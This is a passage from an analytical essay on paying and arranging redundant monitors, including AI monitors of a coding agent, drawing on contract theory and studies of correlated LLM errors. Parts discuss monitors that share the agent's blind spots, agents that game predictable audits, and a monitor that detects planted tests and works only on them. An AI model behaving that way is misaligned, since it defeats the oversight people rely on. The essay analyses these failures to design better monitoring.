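Reviewers with the same training, or AI monitors built on the same model, may also miss the same faults. Suppose that when two monitors both work, they see exactly the same thing with probability k, so that they both catch a fault or both miss it. Otherwise, their results are independent. Then k is also the ordinary correlation coefficient between their results.

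To compare the payments with the earlier ones, suppose again that every release contains a fault. The second reviewer changes the outcome only if the first one misses the fault, the two don't see the same thing, and the second catches it. The second reviewer's marginal contribution is therefore

1/4 × (1 − k) × 3/4 = (1 − k) × 3/16

which is the independent figure multiplied by 1 − k. The bonus for each reviewer grows by the same factor, to 16/3 divided by 1 − k.

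| k | Added by the second reviewer (percentage points) | Bonus, each | Expected pay, each | Value at which the second is worth paying, hidden effort | The same, observable effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 5.3 | 5 | 48 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 83 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 9 | 181 | 10.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 53.3 | 41 | 4,320 | 53.3 |
| 1 | 0 | none is enough | – | never | never |

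At k = 0.5 the bonus doubles to 32/3, and the pair misses 5 faults in 32 instead of 2. If a catch is worth 200, the company makes 150.75 with two such reviewers, compared with 177.5 with two independent ones. It makes 149 with one reviewer, so almost all the benefit of the second is lost.

The last two columns differ because overlap does more damage when effort is hidden. If the company can see effort, it pays the second reviewer for one afternoon's work whatever k is, and overlap only reduces what that work achieves. If effort is hidden, overlap also raises both reviewers' pay, so the value needed to justify the second reviewer grows roughly with the square of 1 / (1 − k).

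At k = 1, no payment keeps both reviewers working, because either can skim and the other will still catch everything the two would have caught together. The same would be true of two copies of one AI model with the same input and no randomness in their output.

### Faults that no monitor can see

Overlap is easy to confuse with faults that are invisible to every available monitor, which are a different problem. Suppose half of the faults are invisible to both reviewers, and each reviewer independently catches three-quarters of the rest. The second reviewer then adds 3/32 to the chance of a catch, as at k = 0.5 in the table, and each reviewer again needs a bonus of 32/3.

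However, each reviewer's expected pay is 9 with overlap and 5 with invisible faults. When the reviewers overlap, one who skims still collects the bonus three times in four, because the other catches so much. A skimmer collects it only three times in eight when half the faults are invisible. Expected pay would also be 5 if all faults were visible. To the reviewers, an invisible fault is the same as a release with no fault, so when they are paid for catches, invisible faults raise the bonus but leave expected pay unchanged.

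Invisible faults are a worse problem for the company than overlap between the reviewers. The pair catches 27 faults in 32 when the reviewers overlap, but only 15 in 32 when half the faults are invisible. The company can deal with overlap by replacing one reviewer with someone from a different background. Nobody in the current hiring pool would find the invisible faults, so the company needs a new kind of test or has to prevent those faults.

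The company can't tell from a correlation coefficient alone which problem it has. In the example with invisible faults, the two reviewers' results over all faults have a correlation of 0.6, even though the reviewers work independently on the faults they can see. To find the cause, the company has to check whether some other monitor catches the faults that both reviewers miss.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

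Several studies have compared the errors of large language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They usually report how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This is evidence that models share misconceptions, but it doesn't measure k. A monitor that misses a fault contributes nothing, whatever wrong conclusion it reached, so a company needs to know how often one model is right when another is wrong.

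*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used two collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models, and a third dataset in which 20 models assessed résumés. Pairs of models agreed substantially even when both were wrong. In the 71-model collection, two of Meta's Llama models, one based on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection.

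This second pair also illustrates how much overlap can raise payments. Both models were wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they agreed even more often over the whole test than on their errors, so their answers differed on fewer than 0.13% of the questions. If they were monitors with this record, the second would add less than 0.13 percentage points to the catch rate and would need a bonus more than 750 times its effort cost. These are old models and an extreme pair, but a buyer who saw two different company names could easily have mistaken them for independent monitors.

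The same study found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so choosing the two monitors with the best individual scores can be a mistake. Suppose two strong monitors each catch 90% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, while a weaker monitor catches 70% but misses independently of them. Each has an effort cost of 1. The two strong monitors together catch 94.5% of faults and need total expected pay of 42. One strong monitor and the weaker one together catch 97% and need about 17.5.

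Newer models also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

The paper concludes that consensus doesn't make the answers more reliable. But an OR team needs only one correct monitor among the 15, provided the company can verify a catch, so the relevant figure is the 98.4% of questions that at least one model answered correctly. By that measure the other 14 models are useful, since they cut the misses from the best model's 9.5% to 1.6%. Still, two independent models as good as the best one would do better than all 15, missing only 0.9%. The multiple-choice format probably also inflates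 the 15 models' result, since one of them can guess correctly, and a monitor is much less likely to guess where a fault is.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 difficult questions with ten options each, and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On these questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what random guessing would produce, to 100%. When the answers are scattered, the models probably can't solve the problem. If all 37 models chose the same answer, they may share a misconception, or the official answer may be wrong. An OR team of these models would have failed on all 160 questions in either case, but newer models may well solve some of them. Similarly, a monitor that becomes available next year may detect a fault that every current monitor misses.

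Monitors may also make the same mistakes as the system they are watching. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used language models to judge the answers of other language models. One judge, a version of Google's Gemma 2, assessed nearly 40 models on about 8,700 items each. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, summarises the study's finding that a judge scores a model higher when that model's mistakes resemble the judge's own.

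For the company with the coding agent, this means a monitor's catch rate on a standard set of faults may be too optimistic. If the agent writes a fault because it gets the refund rules wrong, a monitor that gets them wrong in the same way will pass the code. Two monitors from the agent's own model family could look independent on faults written by people and both miss the agent's. The company should therefore measure d on mistakes the agent has made.

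### When another monitor can see something new

Mahran describes each monitor by the groups of inputs it can't tell apart. In this model, a team can distinguish two inputs if at least one member can. Adding a monitor therefore improves what the team can distinguish if and only if the new monitor separates some pair of inputs that no current member separates.

Suppose the agent can produce a correct change, a version of it with a security hole, and a version that rounds payments incorrectly. A security specialist can identify the version with the security hole but can't tell the other two apart. An accountant can identify the version with the rounding error but can't tell the other two apart. Together they can distinguish all three. A second security specialist who makes the same distinctions as the first adds nothing by this standard.

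This condition concerns what monitors are able to see, not how often they notice it. Even if the three original reviewers have the same training and make exactly the same distinctions, the second still adds 18.8 percentage points, because people get tired or distracted and one may notice what another overlooked. Mahran's monitors have no such lapses, since each always responds to the same input in the same way. He treats the randomness in a language model's output as part of the input, so two runs of the same model count as having different inputs.

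The condition can also hold for a monitor that isn't worth paying. A new monitor may be the only one that can tell tabs from spaces, but this helps only if some fault depends on the difference. Even then, the monitor may not recognise the difference as a fault. The marginal contribution in the payment formula accounts for all of this, but the company can estimate it only by testing. Mahran's condition is most useful before testing, for ruling out blind spots that more monitors of the same kind would share.

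Two monitors can therefore lapse independently and still have identical blind spots. The definition of independence that AISI is looking for would have to distinguish independent lapses from shared blind spots. A definition based only on how often monitors fail together would not do this.

A higher bonus can reduce a monitor's lapses and lead it to run extra tests that reveal more than skimming would. But if a monitor can't distinguish a faulty change from a sound one even with maximum effort, it has to give both the same verdict, so it can catch the fault only by also raising a false alarm about the sound change.

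## Other ways to arrange a team paid on the pooled outcome

Replacing a reviewer with someone from a different background changes what a team can catch. A company can also keep the same monitors and change how they work together, without learning anything more about them. In each arrangement below, the company still sees only the pooled outcome, and every release contains a fault unless stated otherwise.

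### One contractor for all the monitors

Suppose the company hires one contractor to run both monitors, instead of paying two reviewers separately. The contractor bears the cost of both and receives a single bonus after a catch, but it could run one monitor and claim to have run two. Running the second costs 1 and adds 3/16 to the chance of the bonus, so a bonus of 16/3 is just enough to make running it worthwhile.

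Each of the two separate reviewers needed the same bonus of 16/3, but the company now pays it once instead of twice, so its expected payment falls from 10 to 5. With m identical monitors, the expected payment falls by a factor of m.

When a separate reviewer reads, the extra catches also earn bonuses for the colleague, who did nothing to cause them. A contractor keeps the whole reward for each monitor's work, so no money goes to a free-rider. The contractor still earns a rent of 3, because it could run only one monitor and collect the bonus three times in four.

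| Monitors at work | Expected pay, separate monitors | Expected pay, one contractor | Value at which the last monitor is worth adding, separate | The same, one contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 48 | 21.3 |
| 3 | 63 | 21 | 1,131 | 341 |
| 4 | 340 | 85 | 23,637 | 5,461 |

If a catch is worth 500, the company should have a contractor run three monitors, but it would use only two if it paid each one separately. Even with a contractor, the catch value needed to justify another monitor grows 16-fold with each one added, so at high values the company still uses about half as many monitors as it would if it could see effort.

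*Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of contract, in which one agent can take any set of hidden actions. The paper points out that payments to a team have to stop each agent from shirking alone, whereas a single agent compares every possible set of actions and picks the one it likes best. The single agent behaves like a company that can see effort but values a catch at the size of the bonus.

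This lets a contractor cheat in a way that separate monitors can't, by swapping one monitor for another. Take the three candidates A, B and C from earlier, who catch 90%, 50% and 50% of faults at effort costs of 1, 0.1 and 0.2. When a catch is worth 100, the company wants A and B to work, and separate bonuses for them add up to about 4.2. A bonus of 2.2 would stop a contractor from dropping either monitor, but the contractor would still gain by replacing A with C, which catches fewer faults at a much lower cost. The company has to offer 4 to prevent the swap, which saves almost nothing compared with separate bonuses. No bonus would make this contractor run A alone, because it would earn more, net of effort, by running B and C when the bonus is below 4, and by running A and B when it is 4 or more.

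With a single contractor, the company only has to choose the bonus, but the best bonus can still be hard to compute. Dütting and colleagues give a fast exact method for success probabilities that satisfy gross substitutes, a condition that redundant monitors can violate, and prove that the problem is NP-hard for submodular success probabilities in general. They also show that the company can get as close as it likes to the best profit by trying a manageable number of bonuses, if it can work out how the contractor would respond to each.

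A contractor's monitors are also more likely to share blind spots, since the same people choose, train and instruct them. Suppose two separate reviewers are fully independent and a catch is worth 200. The company makes 177.5 with the separate reviewers and 182.5 with a contractor whose monitors are equally independent. The company does better with the separate reviewers if the contractor's two monitors see exactly the same thing more than about 12% of the time.

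The contractor may even have a reason to create overlap. Suppose it can run a second copy of its first monitor for 0.3, and the two copies see the same thing half the time. With a bonus of 16/3, the copy earns the contractor 0.2 after costs, while an independent second monitor, which costs 1, earns it nothing. The bonus has to rise to about 7.5 before the contractor prefers the independent monitor. Expected pay is then 7, still less than the 10 for separate reviewers, but the company has to know the cheap copy exists to set the right bonus.

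All of this assumes that the contractor knows how hard its monitors work. That is plausible for a vendor running its own software or for one person reading the code twice. A firm that hires two employees to read the code faces the same problem the company did, so it has to watch them or pay them rents.

### Why side agreements can lower the bill

Separate reviewers can act like a single contractor if they see each other's effort and can make agreements about it. Suppose the company offers each of two reviewers 8/3, half the usual bonus. Without an agreement, only one reads, and the payoffs after effort are 1 for the reader and 2 for the skimmer. If both read, each gets 1.5. The reader can therefore pay the skimmer 0.5 to read as well, and any small addition to the bonuses leaves both better off. Total expected pay is then 5, the same as with a contractor.

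Such a deal doesn't need a court to enforce it if the reviewers keep working together. Suppose they agree to read every release, and if one skims, the other stops reading for good. A reviewer who breaks the agreement gains 0.5 on that release. That reviewer then has to read every later release alone, since otherwise nobody earns a bonus, and loses 0.5 on each one. A reviewer gains nothing overall by breaking the agreement if they care about each release at least half as much as the one before it.

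*Co-location and Incentives* (Winter, 2006) credits papers by Holmström and Milgrom and by Itoh, from around 1990, with the idea that a principal can gain when its agents coordinate. It also cites a 2001 model by Che and Yoo in which agents interact repeatedly, and a 1998 model by Baliga and Sjöström in which they make side contracts.

The company takes a risk by relying on an agreement it can't see. If a catch is worth 200, bonuses of 8/3 give it a profit of 182.5 when the agreement holds and 146 when it doesn't. The usual bonuses of 16/3 give it 177.5 either way, so the lower bonuses are worth trying only if the agreement has at least an 86% chance of holding.

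At the usual bonuses, the reviewers have no reason to make an agreement about effort that goes against the company's interests, because their joint payoff is 8 if both read and 7 if only one does. In *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency*, Babaioff and colleagues report more generally that, under the contract that is best for the principal when nobody randomises, no group of agents can change their effort together in a way that benefits every member. Neither result covers agreements to hide a fault in return for a bribe, which reviewers who trust each other could also make more easily.

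### Calling the second monitor only after silence

A review tool could send each release to one reviewer and pass it to the second only if the first finds nothing. If the tool gives the company just one final report, the company pays both reviewers whenever either finds a problem.

The second reviewer now knows that the first has missed the fault, so reading raises the chance of a catch from 0 to 3/4 and a bonus of 4/3 is enough. The first reviewer still needs 16/3, because if they skim, the second will catch the fault three times in four. Expected pay is 5 for the first reviewer and 1.25 for the second, or 6.25 in total instead of 10. The second reviewer also reads only one release in four.

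If the reviewers differ, hidden effort can reverse the order in which they should work. If the company could see how much effort A and B made, it would send every release to B first, because B is cheap and catches half the faults before the company has to pay for A's time. The expected cost would be 0.6 with B first and 1.01 with A first. When effort is hidden, the company should start with A, because expected pay is then 2.3, compared with 3.0 if B starts. Starting with B costs more because the first reviewer can rely on the second, and A catches nine faults in ten.

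The saving depends on the first reviewer's silence suggesting a missed fault. If only one release in 100 has a fault, silence nearly always means there was nothing to find. The chance that the second reviewer is looking at a faulty release is then about 0.25%, barely different from the chance if both read at the same time and only the first reviewer's misses counted.

| Share of releases with a fault | Second reviewer's bonus, both read at once | Second reviewer's bonus, called after silence | Expected team pay per release, called after silence |
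|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.3 | 1.3 | 6.25 |
| 50% | 10.7 | 6.7 | 8.13 |
| 10% | 53.3 | 49.3 | 9.63 |
| 1% | 533 | 529 | 9.96 |

Working in sequence reduces the second reviewer's bonus by 4, whatever the fault rate. But the company pays bonuses less often when faults are rarer, so the expected saving per release is 3.75 times the fault rate. At a fault rate of 1%, this is less than 0.04 out of 10. A company would gain much more from this arrangement when it already knows something is wrong, for example after an unexplained incident.

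### Seeing a colleague's effort is not enough

The reviewer in that example learned the result of a colleague's work. Winter instead considers workers who can see their colleagues' effort but not the result, as they might in an open-plan office. He finds that this lowers the cost of motivating a team of complements. In the earlier example with two tasks that must both succeed, each worker needed a bonus of 2 to work alongside the other. If the second can see whether the first worked, the first needs only 4/3, because the second will shirk if the first does.

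Winter shows that when reviewers' efforts are substitutes, the payments needed to motivate them don't depend on who sees whose effort. The bonus must already be large enough to motivate a reviewer whose colleague reads carefully, so it doesn't have to change if the reviewer can see the colleague doing so. The published version, *Transparency and incentives among peers* (Winter, 2010), also concludes that substitution impedes the benefits of transparency.

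This result depends on workers not following dominated strategies, meaning ones that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If they could follow them, the second reviewer could threaten to skim whenever the first one does. The first reviewer would then need a bonus of only 16/15, and expected pay for the two would be 6 instead of 10. But the threat isn't credible, because a second reviewer with a bonus of 16/3 who sees a colleague skim would make 3 by reading and nothing by skimming. The first reviewer can predict this and will skim.

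Letting reviewers watch each other therefore saves money only if they also make agreements, as in the previous example. Winter cites a study he wrote with Eric Gould as evidence that the difference matters in practice. It found that baseball players whose roles complement each other tend to raise each other's effort, while players whose roles substitute for each other tend to lower it.

### Reading only some of the time

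In the earlier example of randomised effort, where v = 48 and two reviewers each read 92% of the time, the necessary bonus falls from 5.33 to 4.30. The catch rate also falls, from 93.8% to 90.4%, but at this v the saving in pay is larger than the loss from catching less.

For a pair of reviewers in the running example, randomising beats the alternatives only when a catch is worth between about 44 and 91. Below that range the company should pay one reviewer, and above it the extra misses from randomising cost more than the company saves. Randomising also helps in a similar range around the value at which a third reviewer becomes worthwhile, but the gain there is only about 0.7%.

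Babaioff and colleagues also prove limits on the gain from randomising. The gain disappears as the number of identical OR agents grows, or as agents who work become almost certain to succeed. Suppose identical agents are as likely to fail when they work as to succeed when they shirk, and that this probability is below one half. Randomising then raises profit by at most about 15.5%. For teams with diminishing returns in general, they could prove only that randomising multiplies profit by at most n in a team of n agents, though they conjectured that a fixed limit applies to teams of any size.

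Dütting and colleagues proved that conjecture in 2025, in the same *Black-Box Lifting* paper that studies agents who learn from experience. Their theorem also covers agents with many actions and principals who coordinate the agents' randomising. The theorem doesn't show that the limit is close to 1, but the gains in known examples are modest. In the paper's example, two agents who each work 90% of the time give the principal 183.6 instead of 180.

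In the running example, the company could lose more than it gains by relying on the reviewers to randomise. With bonuses of 4.30, it is also an equilibrium for one reviewer to read every release while the other always skims. At v = 48, the company then makes 29.6, compared with 35.6 if both randomise as planned and 35 under the ordinary contract. Babaioff and colleagues note that people who keep adjusting to each other's behaviour end up at equilibria without randomising, so the bad outcome is more likely.

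A company can get a larger gain by doing the randomising itself. Suppose it privately tells each reviewer to read or skim the next release. It tells both to read 80% of the time, only the first 10% of the time, and only the second 10% of the time. A reviewer told to read doesn't know whether the colleague got the same instruction, and a bonus of 4 is just enough to make that reviewer comply. A reviewer told to skim knows that the colleague is reading, and prefers to skim. The team catches 90% of faults and the company makes 36. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. Unlike independent randomising, it still holds if the bonus rises slightly, but it fails if the reviewers compare instructions or settle into a habit in which only one reads.

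The company could also promise the bonus only to reviewers it has told to read, which would raise its profit to 36.6. Feldman describes contracts that randomise both instructions and payments in this way, and reports that in some settings they can outperform fixed contracts by an unlimited factor. The example that Dütting and colleagues mention involves complements, so it doesn't suggest that redundant monitors offer gains of that size.

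### When free help costs too much

Randomising lowers pay by reducing effort that the company would otherwise have to buy. *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2009) shows that a principal can also gain by refusing free effort.

The example has two agents under the OR rule. Each succeeds 80% of the time if it works, which costs it 1, and 20% of the time if it shirks. Suppose success is worth 4 and the principal pays only one agent. The principal can keep the other agent, which will shirk but still succeed 20% of the time, or remove it from the project.

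| | Idle agent stays | Idle agent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability if the paid agent works | 84% | 80% |
| Success probability if the paid agent shirks | 36% | 20% |
| Bonus needed | 2.08 | 1.67 |
| Principal's profit | 1.61 | 1.87 |

The idle agent adds 4 percentage points to the chance of success when the paid agent works, and 16 points when the paid agent shirks. Its unpaid help therefore makes shirking more attractive, so the principal has to raise the bonus. If the principal could see effort, unpaid help would never reduce its profit.

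Removing the idle agent benefits the principal only when success is worth between about 3 and 10.4. Babaioff and colleagues give 118.75 as the upper end of this range, but that figure doesn't follow from their payment formula. For example, when success is worth 50, the principal makes 40.3 with the idle agent and 38.7 without it. Above 118.75, paying both agents becomes better for the principal than paying one and leaving the other idle.

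With larger teams, the effect also appears at higher values. Suppose the company with the original reviewers can add a free automatic scanner that catches half of all faults, independently of the reviewers. The scanner halves how often each reviewer's work changes the outcome, so both bonuses double. If a catch is worth 200, the company makes 177.5 with two reviewers and no scanner. With the scanner, it makes at most 173.1, again with two reviewers. The scanner would cut missed faults from 1 in 16 to 1 in 32, which is worth 6.25 to the company, but it would raise expected pay by about 10.7.

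Rejecting the scanner would be bad for anyone else harmed by missed faults, and the company can usually avoid it. If the company can tell which faults the scanner caught, it can leave them out of the reviewers' bonuses, and the scanner then doesn't weaken their incentives. The problem arises when the scanner's results are pooled with everyone else's in one report and can't be told apart.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that free help is always worth accepting when agents are complements. Among rules that turn individual successes into a team result, only AND guarantees this whatever the agents' success rates are. Under every other rule, some pair of agents can act as substitutes once the others' results are fixed.

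This also affects how a company should organise two-step monitoring, where one monitor flags a suspicious change and another has to confirm it. Suppose there are two of each. The company could let either confirmer check any flag, or form two fixed pairs. Sharing the flags catches more faults if everybody works equally hard, because a good flag still succeeds when one confirmer fails. But sharing also creates more opportunities to free-ride.

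The same paper gives an example with success rates of 80% and 20%, effort costs of 1 and v = 110. If the monitors share, the principal does best by paying only one flagger and one confirmer. The team then succeeds 71% of the time, and the principal makes about 74. With fixed pairs, it is worth paying all four monitors, which raises the team's success rate to 87% and the principal's payoff to 75.6.

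Fixed pairs have another advantage, according to Winter's analysis. The members of a pair are complements, so letting one see the other's effort does reduce pay. If each confirmer sees whether their partner worked before deciding whether to work, the bonus for each flagger falls from 5.8 to 4.6, and the principal's profit rises to 77.6.

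## What a little more information saves

In all of these arrangements the company sees only one result. It can often learn slightly more, for example by checking what a reviewer did on a given afternoon or by recording who found a fault. The most it can save on a given team is the rent, which is 60 for three careful reviewers, and it can get most of that saving from information that is far from perfect.

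### Checking effort at random

Suppose the company sees a reviewer's effort with probability r. It pays c/r, where c is the cost of effort, if it sees that the reviewer read, and nothing otherwise. For any r above zero, a reviewer who reads receives c on average, and one who skims receives nothing. If c is 1 and r is 1/10, each of the three reviewers receives 10 one time in ten, and the team's expected pay falls from 63 to 3. A reviewer doesn't need to know anything about the others, because their work doesn't affect this payment.

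The checks cost money, but the company can check less often if it raises the payment. If a check costs 2, checking one release in ten adds 0.2 per reviewer, while checking one in a thousand adds 0.002 and requires a payment of 1,000. Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024), in *Contracts with Inspections*, describe this approach but exclude it from their model because it needs an agent who will work for a payment that almost never comes. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, prove that when a principal can commit to random inspections that cost money, there is generally no best contract, because the principal can always save a little more by inspecting less often and paying more.

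A company doesn't need to go that far. If it never wants to pay more than 20 at once, it can check one release in twenty, and checking then costs 0.1 per reviewer. Risk aversion also limits how rare checks should be. The reviewer whose satisfaction is the square root of the payment must be paid 1/r², so expected pay is 1/r and rises as checks become rarer. If a check costs 2, the company should then check about 70% of releases, for a total cost of 2.8 per reviewer.

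The reviewers also have to believe that the checks will happen. Once a reviewer has finished, a check costs the company 2 and probably another 10 in pay, so the company would prefer to skip it. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, notes that a costly audit may no longer be in the principal's interest when it is due, and that outsiders can hardly verify whether the principal is following a random audit policy. A third party who draws the lots and keeps the records would help with both problems.

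A less extreme contract keeps the ordinary bonus for a catch and withholds it from anyone whom a check finds shirking. Eidenbenz and Schmid, in *Combinatorial Agency with Audits*, study this version. If each monitor faces a check with probability π, the smallest bonus is

p_i = c_i / [t(S) − (1 − π) × t(S without i)]

In the running example, the team's expected pay depends as follows on how many of its members, chosen at random, the company checks.

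| Reviewers who read | None checked | One checked | Two checked | Three checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 63 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 340 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 |

The first check saves by far the most. Without checks, a third reviewer who skims loses the bonus in only three faulty releases out of 64. If the company checks one of the three reviewers at random, the skimmer also loses it in a third of the other 60, or 23 releases in total, so the bonus can fall from 64/3 to 64/23. A 5% chance of a check halves the expected pay of a team of three, and a chance of about 1.2% does the same for a team of four. Rare checks therefore work best where redundancy has made the pooled outcome least informative.

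Checks also change how many reviewers the company should hire. If a catch is worth 200 and each check costs 2, the company does best with three reviewers and two checks per release. It then earns 188.5 and misses one fault in 64, compared with 177.5 and one in 16 for two reviewers without checks. Under the AND rule, by contrast, Eidenbenz and Schmid find that checks are useless if a shirker's task always fails, because a success already proves that everybody worked.

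The company's costs depend a good deal on what it pays reviewers it hasn't checked. Suppose each of three reviewers faces a 10% chance of a check. Paying only those seen working costs an average of 1 per reviewer. The bonus, withheld from those caught shirking, costs 7. A flat fee withheld in the same way costs 10, and it goes to everyone who escapes a check, whatever the team achieves. Park and Song consider such a fee in a variant where the principal does its own monitoring.

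Checks fail if monitors can predict them or fake the evidence. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a control system for long-running AI agents that randomises its audits so that the agent can't predict which claims will be checked, since a predictable audit is no better than none against an agent that games the rules. The system chooses among several kinds of audit on a limited budget and scores a set of audits by the chance that at least one of them works, so the auditors are a redundant team too. It picks the audits with the most detection per unit of cost first, which can leave out a better audit. With a budget of 10, it would pick a check that costs 1 and works 20% of the time, leaving too little for one that costs 10 and works 80% of the time.

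A reviewer might fake the work by opening every file and scrolling to the end without reading. If this passes a check half the time, the payment and expected pay both have to double, but expected pay is still only 2 per reviewer. Reviewers may also resent being checked. Eidenbenz and Schmid assume that agents care only about money, but they cite an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which principals earned 31% less when agents disliked being controlled.

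### Knowing who found the fault

The company may find it easier to record who caught each fault than to watch anyone work. Suppose there are two reviewers and the company pays 4/3 to each one who finds the fault. A reviewer who reads finds it three times in four and so earns 1 on average, while one who skims earns nothing. Total expected pay is 2, compared with 10 when the company sees only the pooled result.

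Paying only the first finder costs the same. If both reviewers read and are equally fast, each has a 15/32 chance of finding the fault first, so the prize has to be 32/15, or about 2.13. The company pays it in 15 cases out of 16, so the expected cost is again 2. With three reviewers, both schemes cost 3 instead of 63.

Bug bounties are a familiar real example. A company pays outsiders for reports of security flaws in its software that it can verify, and usually pays only the first person to report a given flaw. It doesn't see how long anyone searched, and it doesn't pay people who found nothing.

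The size of a bounty then determines how many people search. If a catch is worth 200, a company that could see effort would want four reviewers. A prize of about 4.02 attracts four searchers like them, because a fifth would expect to earn less than an afternoon is worth to them. The company makes 195.2, the same as if it could see effort. A prize of 200, the full value of a catch, would attract about 200 searchers. They would nearly all repeat one another's work, and the company would make nothing.

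A reviewer paid 4/3 for every find can ignore the competition, but one paid only for finding the fault first has to estimate how many rivals there are and how fast they work. If one of two reviewers is always faster, the slower one wins only when the faster one misses the fault, and so needs a prize of 16/3 for the search to be worthwhile. Offering that prize to both raises total expected pay from 2 to 5.

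Either rule can also encourage reviewers to collude. When the company pays every finder, one reviewer can read and pass the answer to the other, and the pair earns 2 for one afternoon's work. In the race, two reviewers who both read earn just enough to cover their effort, but if only one reads, they have 0.6 left over to share. Side agreements therefore reduce effort under these rules, whereas they raised it under the pooled bonus.

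Tracing a catch to its finder may take hours, but the company doesn't have to trace every one. If it traces a random quarter of the catches and pays each identified finder 16/3, the same as the ordinary pooled bonus, expected pay is again 2. This saves money if tracing one catch costs less than about 34 afternoons.

*Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2023) studies the general case in which the principal sees each agent's own result. The principal loses nothing by basing each agent's pay on that result alone. No agent's pay then depends on what the others do, so the principal doesn't have to worry about equilibria among them. Choosing whom to hire and how hard each should work is still difficult. With diminishing returns and n agents, guaranteeing much more than 1/n of the best profit is NP-hard. The paper gives a fast algorithm that secures about 63% of the reward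 under the best contract, minus a small loss, but that reward is counted before anyone is paid, so the guarantee is weak when pay takes up most of it.

Sometimes reviewers work in sequence and the final report overwrites the first. In *Washed Out by the Crowd*, Ye (2026) asks how an organisation can reward the first reviewer in this case. Suppose effort raises the chance that the first report is right from 60% to 90%, and later reviewers preserve 95% of correct reports and repair 80% of wrong ones. A bonus for a correct final report has to be about 22 times the cost of effort, because later reviewers will probably repair a wrong first report anyway. A bonus for agreement between the first and last reports needs to be only 4.4 times the cost, because a first report that survives review was probably right.

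Ye proves that rewarding agreement takes the smaller bonus whenever later reviewers repair more than half of the mistakes, provided that both kinds of bonus reward effort at all. If later reviewers copy what they receive, they always agree, so a bonus for agreement achieves nothing. A company that has kept the first report and eventually learns the truth can compare the two directly, which in this example requires a bonus of 3.3. Keeping old versions of a report is therefore useful even if nobody reads them at the time. Ye's analyst can't choose what to report, but a real reviewer who earns a bonus for agreement would have some reason to write whatever later reviewers are likely to accept.

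### Planting faults

A record of who found what can also indicate how many faults everybody missed. Suppose two reviewers each find 12 faults over a year, 9 of them in common. The second reviewer found 9 of the first one's 12, which suggests a detection rate of three in four and a total of 16 faults. Together they found 15, so one probably got through. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method works only if the reviewers miss faults independently, and it leaves out any faults that neither reviewer is able to see, however many there are.

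To learn more about misses, the company can plant faults, see whether the reviewers report them, and remove them before the release. It then knows about every planted fault they miss without waiting for an incident. It also knows what a correct report should contain, so it doesn't have to pay anyone to verify the report.

The company does better to plant a fault in one reviewer's copy than to plant the same fault in everyone's. If the merged report names a fault that only one reviewer was shown, that reviewer must have read the changes. Planting the same fault in front of the whole team doesn't solve the free-rider problem if the company still sees only a merged report. It makes faults more common, but with pay for catches the fault rate doesn't affect a team's expected pay, so two reviewers would still cost 10.

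Suppose the company plants such a fault in one copy in ten. A bonus of 13.3 for finding it is then enough to make reading worthwhile, compared with 133 when the company relied on real faults in one release in 100. Expected pay is 1 per release. The reviewers need to know how often the company plants faults, but they don't need to know anything about one another. But they must not compare copies, since that would reveal which faults were planted.

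The method gets more expensive if planted faults look artificial. Expected pay rises to 2.3 if anyone who skims can spot half of them, and to 13 if they can spot nine in ten.

A monitor that can recognise a test before it decides how hard to work is a more serious problem. It can read the tests carefully and skim everything else, so the company will measure a detection rate of 75% when the true rate on real faults is zero. No bonus for catching planted faults fixes this, and the company may hire fewer monitors because the results look good. To guard against this, the company could plant mistakes that the AI agent has actually made, and compare the detection rate on them with the rate on real faults that were discovered some other way.

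### Paying for a closer look

So far each check has revealed one simple fact, but a principal may have several things it could inspect, at different costs. In the model of Ezra and colleagues, a single agent chooses among several actions. The principal can inspect some of them and withhold payment if it finds that the agent didn't take the agreed action.

In their example, a success is worth 1. The agent can do a good job, which costs 0.35 and always succeeds, or a mediocre one, which costs 0.1 and succeeds half the time. Doing nothing succeeds one time in ten. Inspecting whether the agent did the good job costs 0.1. With no inspection, the principal has to pay 0.5 and keeps 0.5. If it always inspects, it can pay 0.35 and keeps 0.55. It does best by inspecting a third of the time and paying 0.375, which leaves 0.592. (The paper gives 0.607, for a payment of 0.35 with inspection three times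 in seven. At that payment, though, the agent would be slightly better off doing nothing and hoping to succeed by luck without an inspection.)

Ezra and colleagues give fast methods for finding the best fixed policy, in which the principal always inspects the same items, and the best random policy. The method for random policies requires that inspecting one more item costs no more when the inspector is already looking at others. This is plausible for monitoring software that covers several activities at once. For a somewhat broader class of costs, finding the best random policy takes an exponential number of queries.

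A principal who cannot inspect what the agent did may still be able to pay for a better evaluation of the result. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues give the example of a company that buys code from an AI service. Compiling the code is almost free but reveals little about its quality, while a human expert's opinion is more informative but costs more. The contract specifies which results of the first evaluation will lead to a second, and what the company will pay for each combination of results.

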